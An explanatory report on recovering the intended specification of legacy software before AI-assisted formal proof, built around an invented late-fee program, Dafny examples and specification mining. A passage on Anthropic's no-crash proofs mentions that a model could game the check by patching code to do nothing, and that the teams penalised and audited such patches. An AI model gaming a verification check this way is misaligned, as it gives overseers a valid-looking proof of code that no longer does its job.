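# Recovering the intended specification of a legacy system before AI proves it correct

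## What a proof of correctness says, and what it takes for granted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a specification requires. A specification states precisely what the program must do, in a notation that lets a tool called a verifier check the code against it. The verifier's result holds for every allowed input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose to try. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and some of the cryptography in Linux this way.

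A legacy system is software still in use whose original requirements are lost, incomplete or out of date. It can't be proved correct straight away because there is no complete, current specification to prove it against. A person or, increasingly, a language model first has to infer a specification of what the owners wanted, using the code, recorded runs and whatever documents and people remain. How much to trust a proof against this inferred specification depends on what a proof establishes, which is less than readers might assume from the phrase "proved correct".

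### A small proof

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, used division by repeated subtraction to show how a proof about code could work. Here is a version of that program in the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in:

```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires 0 <= x && 0 < y
  ensures  x == r + y * q && 0 <= r < y
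{
  r := x;  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q && 0 <= r
  {
    r := r - y;  q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must hold before the code runs. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the code guarantees afterwards. Here it fixes q as the quotient and r as the remainder. An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point or, for a whole system, in every state. The verifier needs one here because the loop may repeat any number of times, and no tool can check every possible number of repetitions.

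Given the invariant, three checks suffice. First, the invariant holds on entry, when r is x and q is 0. Second, each iteration preserves it, because subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q leaves r + y·q unchanged, and r can't drop below zero because the body only runs while y ≤ r. Third, when the loop stops, r is smaller than y, which together with the invariant gives the postcondition.

Hoare's own version required only that the numbers be non-negative, so it allowed y = 0, for which the loop never ends. His proof was still valid because it established only that the result is right *if* the program finishes, a limit Hoare pointed out. Dafny also requires a proof that the loop terminates, which is why the version above needs `0 < y`. Both proofs are sound, but they establish different things about the same few lines, so a reader has to check the theorem to know what was proved.

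In a machine-checked proof, software has confirmed every step. Dafny passes the logical work to an automatic solver. With a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, a person or an AI writes out the argument and a checker accepts or rejects it. In both cases, the proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms.

Hoare made the guarantee of a correctness proof conditional on the language implementation obeying the proof's axioms. Axioms for ordinary integers, for example, can fail on a machine because its arithmetic can overflow. Verifiers also have bugs. Donaldson (2026) recalls in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that randomly generated programs led to fifty fixes in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, but is not fully convinced that such bugs pose much danger in practice. For legacy systems, the larger risk is probably that the theorem does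 not state what the system was intended to do.

### The late-fee program

This report uses an invented example from here on. A company's policy is to charge a fee of 2% of the balance, capped at 50.00, on any bill of 100.00 or more that is at least 30 days overdue. An old program charges the fee. Amounts are in cents, and both the policy and the program round fractions of a cent down.

```
method LateFee(balance: int, days: int, branch: int) returns (fee: int)
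{
  if branch == 47 || balance < 10000 || days <= 30 { return 0; }
  fee := balance * 2 / 100;
  if fee > 5000 { fee := 5000; }
}
```

The code differs from the policy in two places. It charges a fee only when `days > 30`, so a customer who owes 400.00 on day 30 is charged 0.00 instead of the policy fee of 8.00. It also exempts branch 47, with no explanation anywhere.

A system's intended behaviour, implemented behaviour and specification can all differ. The intended behaviour is what the people responsible for the system want or wanted it to do. The implemented behaviour is what the code does, defects included. The specification is a separate text that somebody writes, and a proof shows only that the implemented behaviour matches the specification. If an engineer writes the specification from the policy, the verifier correctly rejects the program. If a language model writes it from the code,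 copying `days > 30` and the exemption, the verifier correctly accepts the same program.

The policy sentence is good evidence of the intended behaviour, but not quite the same thing. Branch 47 may have had an agreement with its customers that was never recorded in the policy document, in which case the code is right and the document is incomplete. The discussion below treats the 30-day rule as intended and leaves open what was intended for branch 47.

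A proof may not even establish how the implemented code behaves if it concerns a formal model, which restates the code in another notation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a language model translating code for a prover can drop an error path, and every proof about the translation will still succeed.

### Faithful, weak, misled and vacuous specifications

Comparing sets of behaviours makes it easier to distinguish the ways a specification can miss the intention. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, write Beh(R), Beh(I) and Beh(S) for the sets of behaviours that the requirement, the implementation and the specification allow. For a program like the late-fee one, a behaviour is an input paired with an output. A specification with precondition P and postcondition Q allows every pair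 that satisfies "if P holds of the input, then Q holds of the pair".

Verification succeeds when Beh(I) ⊆ Beh(S), that is, when the specification allows everything the code does. Beh(R) does not appear in this condition.

A faithful specification allows exactly the intended behaviour. A weak one also allows behaviour nobody intended, so faulty code can satisfy it. A misled one includes a defect of the code as a requirement. A vacuous one is satisfied by any program, for example because no input meets its precondition. The table applies these four kinds to a bill of 400.00 on day 30, at a branch other than 47.

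| Specification | Relation between the sets | Late-fee version | Allows 8.00? | Allows 0.00? | Old program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Beh(S) = Beh(R) | The policy, plus any exemption that proves to be intended | Yes | No | Fails |
| Weak | Beh(S) contains all of Beh(R) and more | The fee lies between 0.00 and 50.00 | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Misled | Beh(S) includes a defective pair from Beh(I) and leaves out the intended one | No fee until day 31; branch 47 exempt | No | Yes | Passes |
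| Vacuous | Beh(S) contains every pair | Applies only to bills that are both over 100.00 and under 50.00 | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The old program fails only the faithful specification, and that failure is the useful result. Wang and colleagues stress that a pass is not always good news when nobody knows whether the code is right. A long specification can also mix the categories, so that it is faithful about the cap, weak about rounding and misled about day 30.

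Weak specifications tend to look correct. The Dafny guide has an absolute-value method whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so a body that always returns 0 satisfies it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a weak specification that is harder to spot, which GPT-4 wrote for a method that finds the common elements of two lists. It requires that every element of the result occur in both inputs and that the result have no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but a method that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because the specification never requires a shared element to appear in the result.

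A single declaration can make a formal statement vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus reproduce a case in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false step, from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right value is 45). The model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise never holds and the false statement becomes provable.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs. Its task instructions set three requirements for a specification. The preconditions must admit every input that the corrected code legitimately handles, the postconditions must be true of the intended behaviour, and they must be strong enough that only a correct implementation satisfies them. Each requirement refers to the correct behaviour, so you can't check any of them using only code of unknown quality.

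### Assumptions about the world

A program's owners may not get what they wanted even if its specification is faithful, because what they wanted usually lies outside the computer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a scheme for dealing with this problem in the 1990s, and Zave points to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" as its mature form.

Jackson and Zave's best-known example, from *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (1995), is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying. The controlling software can't detect anyone entering, but it receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. "Entries never exceed payments" is a requirement, a wish about the world, and no program can therefore implement it as it stands. The specification has to be written in terms of coins,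 pushes and locks. A fact about the equipment, that visitors cannot push a locked barrier, connects the specification to the requirement.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the relation in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the domain assumptions, which are true of the environment whatever the machine does. S is the specification. R is the requirement, a condition on the world, so it covers more than the input–output pairs above. The line means that R must follow from E and S without further knowledge of the environment.

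Jackson's lift example shows how much a system's correct behaviour depends on E. The software switches the motor off when the sensor at a floor comes on, which happens when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch short. If wear made the car coast 12 inches, it would stop 3.75 inches too high, and the software would still meet its specification. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives a more serious case, the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane aquaplanes.

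The late-fee requirement concerns customers and calendar days, but the program receives only an integer called `days`. If the job that fills in that field counted the due date as day 1, a bill 30 days overdue would arrive with `days` equal to 31. The comparison `days > 30` would then be right, and a "corrected" specification with `days >= 30` would charge people a day early. In this example the field holds the true count, so the comparison is a defect, but a reader can't tell that from the three lines of the program's body. The scheme therefore requires recovering both the specification and the programmers' assumptions about the program's surroundings, and checking whether those assumptions still hold. Van Lamsweerde notes that such assumptions tend to shift as the world around the system changes, and a legacy system has been in use for decades.

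### Cheap proofs and old code

Until recently, few people had to worry about any of this, because proofs took too much work. The verified kernel seL4 has, by Donaldson's account, 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, and adding one feature took about a person-year of re-verification. Donaldson dates a step change in formal proof to the frontier language models of late 2025. Formal proof suits these models unusually well because the checker rejects wrong proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on proving designs of real systems correct, also describes the effort of proof as falling greatly, and the large AI-assisted proofs of 2026 support this.

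No checker can do for a specification what a proof checker does for a proof. Donaldson states that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the theorem statement or in the definitions behind it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) similarly argues that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They write for a company that sells verification work, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the academic authors reach much the same one. In Lahiri's account, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

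With new software, you can at least ask the user. Some new projects can also pick a target whose specification is already clean. Donaldson's current project is software for serving language models, where the correct output is a well-defined mathematical function, which Donaldson calls unusual for a large system. With a legacy system, the people who wanted it may have left, the documents cover only some cases, and the code is often the only complete record. The code determines what happens in every case, including day 30 and branch 47, but it doesn't show which behavior was intended and which was a mistake. A specification inferred from wrong code alone will, as Wang and colleagues put it, "simply encode the wrong behavior".

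An engineer can prove some properties of a legacy system, such as the absence of crashes, without recovering anyone's intention. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, observes that even when nobody knows exactly what a customer wants, it is safe to assume they don't want random crashes or security holes. But proving the absence of crashes would reveal nothing wrong with the late-fee program, which returns 0.00 on day 30 without any error.

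## Choosing what to prove about an old system

A proof about an old system can try to establish one of four things: that the system has no crashes or memory errors, that it agrees with a public standard, that a replacement is equivalent to the old program, or that the system has the full intended behaviour. Each target requires someone to recover more of the intention behind the system than the one before. Now that proofs take little effort, the choice depends mostly on where the specification will come from and which failures would do harm.

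### Absence of crashes and memory errors

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. These errors make up as much as 70% of the security bugs in the Chromium browser, according to *Escaping Isla Nublar*, a post by the formal methods company Galois. No owner wants them, so a tool can generate a specification ruling them out without asking anyone.

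*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem pursued this target in 123 open-source libraries at once in October 2026. They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. A library doesn't run by itself, so its developers write a fuzz harness, a small program whose entry point takes a string of bytes and feeds it to some of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such harnesses for many open-source libraries.

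A fuzz test that passes shows that none of the byte strings tried so far caused a crash. Anthropic and Theorem wanted a proof for every byte string up to a size limit. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the process works:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code it adds checks called sanitizers, which make the program crash on an invalid memory access that might otherwise pass unnoticed.
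2. A tool combines this executable with Theorem's formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the theorem. It states that for every input under 64 MB the program ends normally, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out memory. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
3. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
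4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched executable, and Claude proves that one.

Patching makes cheating possible, since a program rewritten to do nothing can't crash. The teams therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Lim and colleagues add that some of the bugs appear only with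 inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Some harnesses check more than memory safety. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. In that case, the no-crash theorem also covers the round trip.

The theorem assumes a model with one thread, a fixed memory budget and no dynamically loaded code, and it doesn't cover misbehaving hardware. The proofs also concern RISC-V executables, whereas many old systems run on other processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented an end-to-end proof for a Linux program on x86, which is far more widely used but harder to model. Leip works on the executable rather than the source code so that the proof doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler and the method works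 for any programming language. That should appeal to owners of legacy systems, some of whom no longer have source code that matches what they run.

A more serious limit is that the proof covers only the ways the harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues, whose group develops fuzzing tools, illustrate this with a small library that opens, reads and closes a stream of data. The harness opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. The read function mistakenly limits each request to the stream's total length instead of its remaining length. On a first read the two lengths are equal, so the theorem that the harness can't crash is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes past the end. Reading in chunks is normal use, so the proof is valid but misses a real bug.

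Lim and colleagues found that the fuzz harnesses for 29 of the libraries with published proofs call an average of 22.1% of the available functions. The average is 6.5% for cJSON, which reads the JSON data format, and 58% for the compression library zlib. In November 2026 zlib's maintainers fixed 14 vulnerabilities, including buffer overflows in four functions, according to OpenNET's *В библиотеке zlib 1.4 устранено 14 уязвимостей* (2026). It is unclear whether the proved harness reaches any of those four functions, but a theorem about one harness doesn't rule out bugs in code that the harness doesn't reach.

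Lim and colleagues propose a broader harness that turns its input bytes into any sequence of calls a well-behaved program could make. The harness has to exclude misuse such as reading from a closed stream, which may well crash through the caller's fault. Their language-model agents extracted rules for legal use from code and documentation, including 234 about the order of calls, and raised average coverage to 89.3%. The researchers checked the harnesses by hand and released them as challenges for others to prove. Proving them will be harder, because the proof needs an invariant that holds in every state a library can reach over an arbitrarily long series of calls. Even proving that a library never crashes therefore requires recovering part of its intended specification, namely which uses are legal.

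If an old in-house system has no fuzz harness to start from, someone has to write these preconditions function by function, and language models can help with that too. Galois built a tool that asks a model which memory each C function must own when it starts and give back when it ends. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, gave acceptable annotations for 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt. The tool tested these annotations but did not prove them, partly because proofs would also have needed loop invariants.

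For the late-fee program, a no-crash proof is trivial in Dafny, whose integers have no upper limit. But suppose the original is in C with 32-bit integers. Doubling a balance of 10,737,418.24 then overflows, and on many machines the result wraps round to a negative number, so the program would charge a fee of −214,748.36. With the sanitizer's check in place, the overflow becomes a crash, which the proof attempt will expose. The engineer then has to ask whether a balance can ever be that large. If it can, a patch has to return some fee, and the no-crash theorem would hold whether that fee were 0.00 or the policy's 50.00.

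The error on day 30 is a logic bug, a conflict between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules that govern it (Anthropic, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, 2026). Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

### Agreement with a public standard

Much old software implements something that already has a written specification, such as a file format, a network protocol or a cipher. Whoever wrote the specification often took some care, because strangers had to build compatible programs from it. The people verifying the old system still have to translate the prose into a formal specification and establish that the system was meant to follow that version of the standard.

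In Anthropic's October work, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the 1996 document that defines the zlib format. The format puts a two-byte header before the compressed data and a four-byte checksum of the original data after it. A conforming decompressor must check both and report an error if either is wrong. A decompressor that skipped the checksum and returned damaged data without reporting an error would still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes, but it would not conform to RFC 1950.

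Standards deliberately leave some things open, though. RFC 1950 leaves the usual compression method to a companion document, RFC 1951, so a reader of the proof should check how much of RFC 1951 the theorem includes. RFC 1951 allows many compressed forms of the same data, including storing it uncompressed, so a program that never saves a byte could conform. Anyone who relies on an old program for its compression ratio is relying on something neither document requires.

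Cryptography suits this target well because its standards are unusually exact. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers standard algorithms such as SHA-3, which computes fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys. Its agents produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated average cost of a few dollars per line of verified Rust code. At that rate, verifying a component of a few thousand lines would cost perhaps ten thousand dollars, which a company might well pay if the component protects its customers' data.

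In November 2026, Google DeepMind moved from verifying single algorithms to verifying a messaging protocol. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof. The proofs verify the core cryptographic protections of Signal, an encrypted messenger, down to machine instructions. Signal's developers publish the protocol's design, but a coding error can undermine even a sound design, and a proof about the compiled code can rule out such errors.

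EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a harness executable for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library behind the Signal app. That description excludes group chats, for instance. Protocol proofs also commonly assume perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can break the underlying ciphers and signatures. Such a proof can rule out a program that sends a key unencrypted, but not a mathematical attack on the cipher.

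Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once a theorem is stated correctly, in principle only the existence of its proof matters, so nobody needs to read three million lines of proof. Reviewers can therefore focus on the theorem, the models it refers to and the software underneath. That software can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified zlib implementation exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran.

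The late fee is the company's own policy, so no public standard defines it. But suppose a consumer law limits late fees to 3% of the balance and forbids them in the first 29 days. The old program complies, because it charges at most 2% and never before day 31. An engineer could prove this, and the company's lawyers would be glad to have the proof. However, the law is a weak specification of what the company wanted, because it only protects customers from overcharging, and the program undercharges on day 30.

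Old systems can also break a standard by design. A program may accept malformed files because one important supplier has always sent them. The proof attempt will flag this as a violation, but fixing it would make the program reject that supplier's files.

### Equivalence with the old program

Owners often want to replace an old system, not certify it. They may be moving from C to Rust to get rid of memory errors, or leaving a machine that nobody makes any more. An equivalence proof then takes the old program itself as the specification. If P describes the legal inputs, the theorem is:

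for every input x, if P(x) holds, then New(x) = Old(x)

With both versions of the late-fee calculation written as Dafny functions, the whole specification is one line:

```
lemma SameFee(balance: int, days: int, branch: int)
  ensures NewFee(balance, days, branch) == OldFee(balance, days, branch)
{ }
```

A lemma is a theorem that Dafny must prove, and the empty body leaves the proof to its automatic solver. The solver looks for an input on which the two fees differ. If the new version rounds to the nearest cent, the solver will find an input such as a balance of 100.40, on which the old program charges 2.00 and the new one 2.01. It will also find a difference if the new version lacks the exemption for branch 47, even though nobody knows why the exemption exists.

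Loops make the proof harder because the two programs may compute the same answer in different ways. For example, to show that a single division instruction can replace Hoare's repeated subtraction, you still need the invariant that links the quotient and the remainder on every pass. Compiler researchers have long worked on a related problem called translation validation, proving for each compilation that the output preserves the meaning of the input. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) applies language models to this task for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. Strict equality is often too strong a requirement for compilers, because they may choose any result where the source program leaves it undefined. The usual requirement is that the output do nothing the source doesn't permit.

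For legacy systems too, someone has to decide which inputs count and which effects the replacement must match. A replacement with unlimited integers is not equivalent to a 32-bit original that overflows, unless the input condition P excludes balances large enough to cause overflow. Log messages, file layouts and the order of records might be irrelevant, or another program might depend on them. Making these decisions requires knowing some of what the system was intended to do, though much less than writing a full specification would.

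Differential testing runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results. It takes less work than an equivalence proof, needs no formal model or verifier, and works even if the old system is an executable that nobody can read. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project combined proof and testing in one case. It generated a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, along with a proof that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. A further test ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest turned out to be known edge cases. The test probably matters as much as the proof here, because a proof can only refer to a written account of how CPython behaves, while the test ran CPython itself.

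A rate of 99.95% still leaves about 850 programs with different results. In a run of a million bills, the same rate would mean a changed charge for 500 customers. Differences that the test inputs never trigger are more worrying. If the replacement drops the exemption for branch 47, and the test generator picks branch numbers at random from all 32-bit integers, each test has less than one chance in four billion of revealing the omission. Even 1.7 million tests would have less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of revealing it. Recorded bills would work far better if they included a late one from branch 47. An equivalence proof finds the omission however rare the branch is.

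Neither method can find a defect that the old program already has. Both use Beh(Old), the old program's set of behaviours, as the specification, so on day 30 they require a fee of 0.00. A replacement that followed the policy and charged 8.00 would fail. *LACE* (2026) raises the same concern in chip design, where engineers compare a processor with a trusted reference model. The comparison assumes that the reference has no bugs, which is unrealistic when language models modify the design.

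Whether to keep or correct an old defect is a separate decision, but proving equivalence can still help after that decision. If the owners decide to charge from day 30, the engineer can add `requires days != 30` to the lemma and prove that the new program agrees with the old one on every other day. A short separate specification covers day 30. The owners then know that the correction changed only what they asked for.

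### Full intended behaviour

The most demanding target is a specification of what the owners wanted, wherever that differs from the code. For the late fee it could look like this:

```
requires branch != 47
ensures  fee == if balance < 10000 || days < 30 then 0
                else if balance * 2 / 100 > 5000 then 5000
                else balance * 2 / 100
```

The old program fails on day 30, as it should. The precondition excludes branch 47 because nobody has yet established what the company intended there, so a proof with this precondition guarantees nothing about it. Anyone who publishes the result needs to mention this, or readers will assume the proof covers every customer.

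This specification has to come from policies, records and people, because neither the code nor a public document supplies it. That is why this target takes so much more work than the others, even when the proof is easy. For a small payroll or billing program, working out the rules may well now take longer than proving that the code follows them.

An incomplete specification of intent can still be useful. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about the design of a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The proof covers a formal model of the design, not the running code. The designers cared most that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its processing fee when executed. This rule wasn't obvious from the mechanism, because the design lets some accounts spend from the reserve that normally protects such payments. The manual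 proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and Category Labs would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of it.

An engineer could pick out similar properties for the late fee and ask the billing department to confirm them:

- The fee is never more than 50.00.
- A larger balance never leads to a smaller fee.
- Two customers with the same balance and the same number of days overdue pay the same fee.

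The old program satisfies the first two if its integers can't overflow. It fails the last, and the verifier can report a pair of bills that shows the failure: 400.00 at 40 days costs 8.00 at branch 46 and nothing at branch 47. An engineer can take that pair to someone who might remember why the branches differ. But none of these properties exposes the error on day 30. A property that does has to include the number 30, which comes from the policy.

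### Matching the target to the harm

The following table applies the targets to four faults in the late-fee program or its replacement. "Copied" means the theorem requires the replacement to reproduce the fault.

| Fault | No crashes | The invented law | Equivalence | Full intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge balances overflow in the 32-bit original | Found | Missed | Copied, unless P excludes them | Found |
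| Original charges nothing on day 30 | Missed | Missed | Copied | Found |
| Replacement rounds to the nearest cent | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Replacement drops the exemption for branch 47 | Missed | Missed | Found | Open until someone learns whether the exemption was intended |

A no-crash proof is enough when the harm you fear is a crash or a break-in. Code that reads files from strangers is the clearest case, because an attacker chooses the input and will look for one that fuzzing missed. Even a failed attempt at a proof can be worthwhile for the bugs it finds. Tolmach and Klaus write that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They add that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct.

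Proving that a system follows a standard is enough when outsiders judge its output by that standard, as when other programs have to open the compressed files it produces. Proving that the new system is equivalent to the old one is enough when the old results are acceptable and the main risk is that the move will change them. If customers, auditors and other programs have adapted to what the old system does, the owners may want the new one to match it even in odd cases. Differential testing can often replace a proof if the company can reverse a wrong result cheaply and run the old system alongside the new one for a while. It's a poor choice when getting a rare case wrong would be expensive.

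All the easier proof targets miss wrong answers that look plausible. A fee of 0.00 looks like any other fee, and the customer who benefits has no reason to complain. The same kind of error would be much worse in a program that calculates pensions or drug doses, where the person affected may be unable to notice it. If such an error would do serious harm, someone has to recover the rule itself, whatever else the engineers prove.

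Few systems need their intended specification recovered in full. In a billing system, an engineer might prove that the module that reads incoming files can't crash, that the encryption follows its standard, and that the new invoice formatter matches the old one. Finding the policy and asking about branch 47 is worthwhile only for the late-fee calculation, which is a few lines long.

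## Mining rules from code and recorded runs

When no policy document survives, the best evidence of what an old system should do is often its code and the records of its runs. Specification mining automatically infers rules from this evidence. Researchers had been doing it for about twenty years before language models could write specifications, and some of the newest tools still build on their methods. But mined rules describe implemented behaviour, so inferring the intended behaviour requires a further assumption.

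### Rules that held in every recorded run

The most widely used miner is Daikon, which looks for formulas that held every time a program ran. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe how it works. On the late-fee program the steps would be these:

1. An instrumenter adds instructions that write out the program's variables whenever a procedure starts or returns. Running the program then produces a trace, a record of the states and steps of one real run. For each bill, the trace holds `balance`, `days` and `branch` at the start and `fee` at the end.
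2. Daikon fills in formula templates with these variables. It has 75 kinds, such as x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≤ y and y = ax + b. It also looks for rules that hold only at one particular return statement.
3. Daikon assumes at first that every candidate is true, then tests the candidates against the records. One contradiction is enough to discard a candidate, so a single fee of 2.00 eliminates "the fee is always 0.00".
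4. For each survivor, Daikon calculates how likely the pattern would be in random data, and drops the ones that could easily be coincidences. A yes-or-no field has a one in eight chance of being "yes" in three random records out of three, but only about one in a million for 20 out of 20.
5. Daikon leaves out any rule that follows from the others.

Ernst and colleagues demonstrate this on a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed) stored in a fixed-size array. Daikon finds two rules that a programmer could have written: the index of the top item always lies between −1 and the last position in the array, and `isFull` returns true exactly when the index equals that last position. But Daikon also reports that no item on the stack is ever null (empty), which is true only because the test program never put a null there. The output presents all three rules in the same way, so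 a reader has to know the stack's purpose to tell which one is accidental. The researchers treat such accidental rules as useful information about the tests, since a rule like "x < 10" can mean that nobody tried large values.

### What a thousand bills leave out

Suppose the company has 1,000 recorded bills, and one in five is large enough and late enough to incur a fee. The largest balance is 2,400.00, on a late bill. The fee cap only takes effect above 2,500.00, so it never appears in the records, and the miner reports that no fee exceeds 48.00.

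The chance test in step 4 may not help here. Few customers run up balances large enough for a fee near 50.00, so real fees aren't spread evenly between 2.00 and 50.00. If they were, the odds of 200 fees all being 48.00 or less would be about 1 in 5,000, and the limit would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

A sample can miss rare cases altogether. If branch 47 issues one bill in 2,000, the chance that a sample of 1,000 bills contains none of its bills is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%. Even a bill from branch 47 reveals the exemption only if any other branch would have charged a fee on it. About one bill in 10,000 meets both conditions, so the company would need roughly 30,000 bills for a 95% chance of including one. These figures assume a random sample. The exemption will never appear in records from a region without branch 47, however many there are.

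The miner also reports that only bills more than 30 days overdue incur a fee, which matches the code but not the policy. More records can't correct this, because every bill on day 30 has a fee of 0.00 and so adds support to the wrong rule.

A verifier can remove some of these errors. Ernst and colleagues recommend using Daikon to propose rules and a verifier to check whether they hold for every input. In their experiments with ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, over 95% of Daikon's rules were provable, and Daikon found over 90% of the rules that the verification needed. The table shows the result a verifier would give for each of four rules mined from the late-fee records, assuming the sample contains no late bill from branch 47.

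| Mined rule | True of the code? | True of the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| No fee is negative | Yes | Yes |
| No fee exceeds 48.00 | No: a late bill of 2,500.00 costs 50.00 | No |
| Every bill of 100.00 or more that is over 30 days overdue incurs a fee | No: branch 47 charges nothing | Yes, but the policy may omit an agreed exemption |
| Only bills more than 30 days overdue incur a fee | Yes | No |

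The verifier can fill in the middle column, and so correct errors caused by a small sample, but it can't fill in the right-hand column. The rule about day 30 passes, so anyone who adopts it has a misled specification and a valid proof that the code meets it. Likewise, the 95% figure measures agreement with the code.

A proof often requires intermediate facts, such as loop invariants, that no owner ever had an opinion about. A mined fact of this kind only needs to be true of the code and useful in the proof, whether or not anyone intended it.

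### Rules about the order of calls

Daikon finds rules about values at one point in a program, but many rules are about order, such as opening a file before reading it. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes how to learn such ordering rules from traces of programs' calls to a library.

The example is a network server, which has to create a socket (an endpoint for connections), bind it to an address, listen, accept each connection, read and write, and close everything. The miner records every call with its arguments and result, then groups calls that share a value. For example, if `socket` returns 7, the miner groups that call with later calls that use 7. It replaces the particular numbers with standard names, so that connection 8 and connection 10 look alike. It then learns an automaton from these groups. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each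 arrow stands for a call and any path from start to finish is a permitted sequence. The miner then removes the arrows that the recorded sequences rarely follow, and an expert inspects the rest.

The miner has to generalise, because a server that reads twice in one trace and five times in another may presumably read any number of times. Ammons and colleagues point to a theorem by E. Mark Gold that implies no method can always generalise correctly from correct examples alone. Any finite set of examples fits both a rule that permits only finitely many sequences and a rule that permits infinitely many. A miner therefore needs a built-in preference, such as one for small automata.

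The example server has a bug on one rare path, where it returns without closing its socket. Most runs never take that path, so the miner can still infer that programs close their sockets, and a verifier that explores every path can then find the bug. The main attraction of mining is that imperfect programs can yield a rule that helps find their own bugs.

An experiment with X11, a windowing system for Unix, shows how much this depends on the traces. X11 has a written rule that a program claiming the "selection", which is used for cut and paste, must pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find the rule when the researchers trained it on all their programs, because too many broke it. They then went through 16 programs one at a time. Whenever a trace didn't fit the current automaton, an expert decided whether to widen the automaton or reject the trace.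 The expert rejected five, two from programs with bugs and three from programs that used the selection legitimately for a purpose the written rule didn't cover. The final automaton, with six states and nine arrows, closely matched the English text, but producing it required an expert who could tell a bug from a legitimate exception.

Removing rare arrows can also remove intended behavior. Suppose the billing system normally calls a procedure to post the fee but skips it for branch 47. If the skip appears only once in 2,000 late bills, a miner would discard that path as noise, whether it came from a programmer's mistake or a signed agreement.

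### Contradictions between programmers' beliefs

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues inferred rules from source code without running it, so they could examine paths that no test reaches. They treated each line as evidence of what its programmer believed, and distinguished two kinds of belief.

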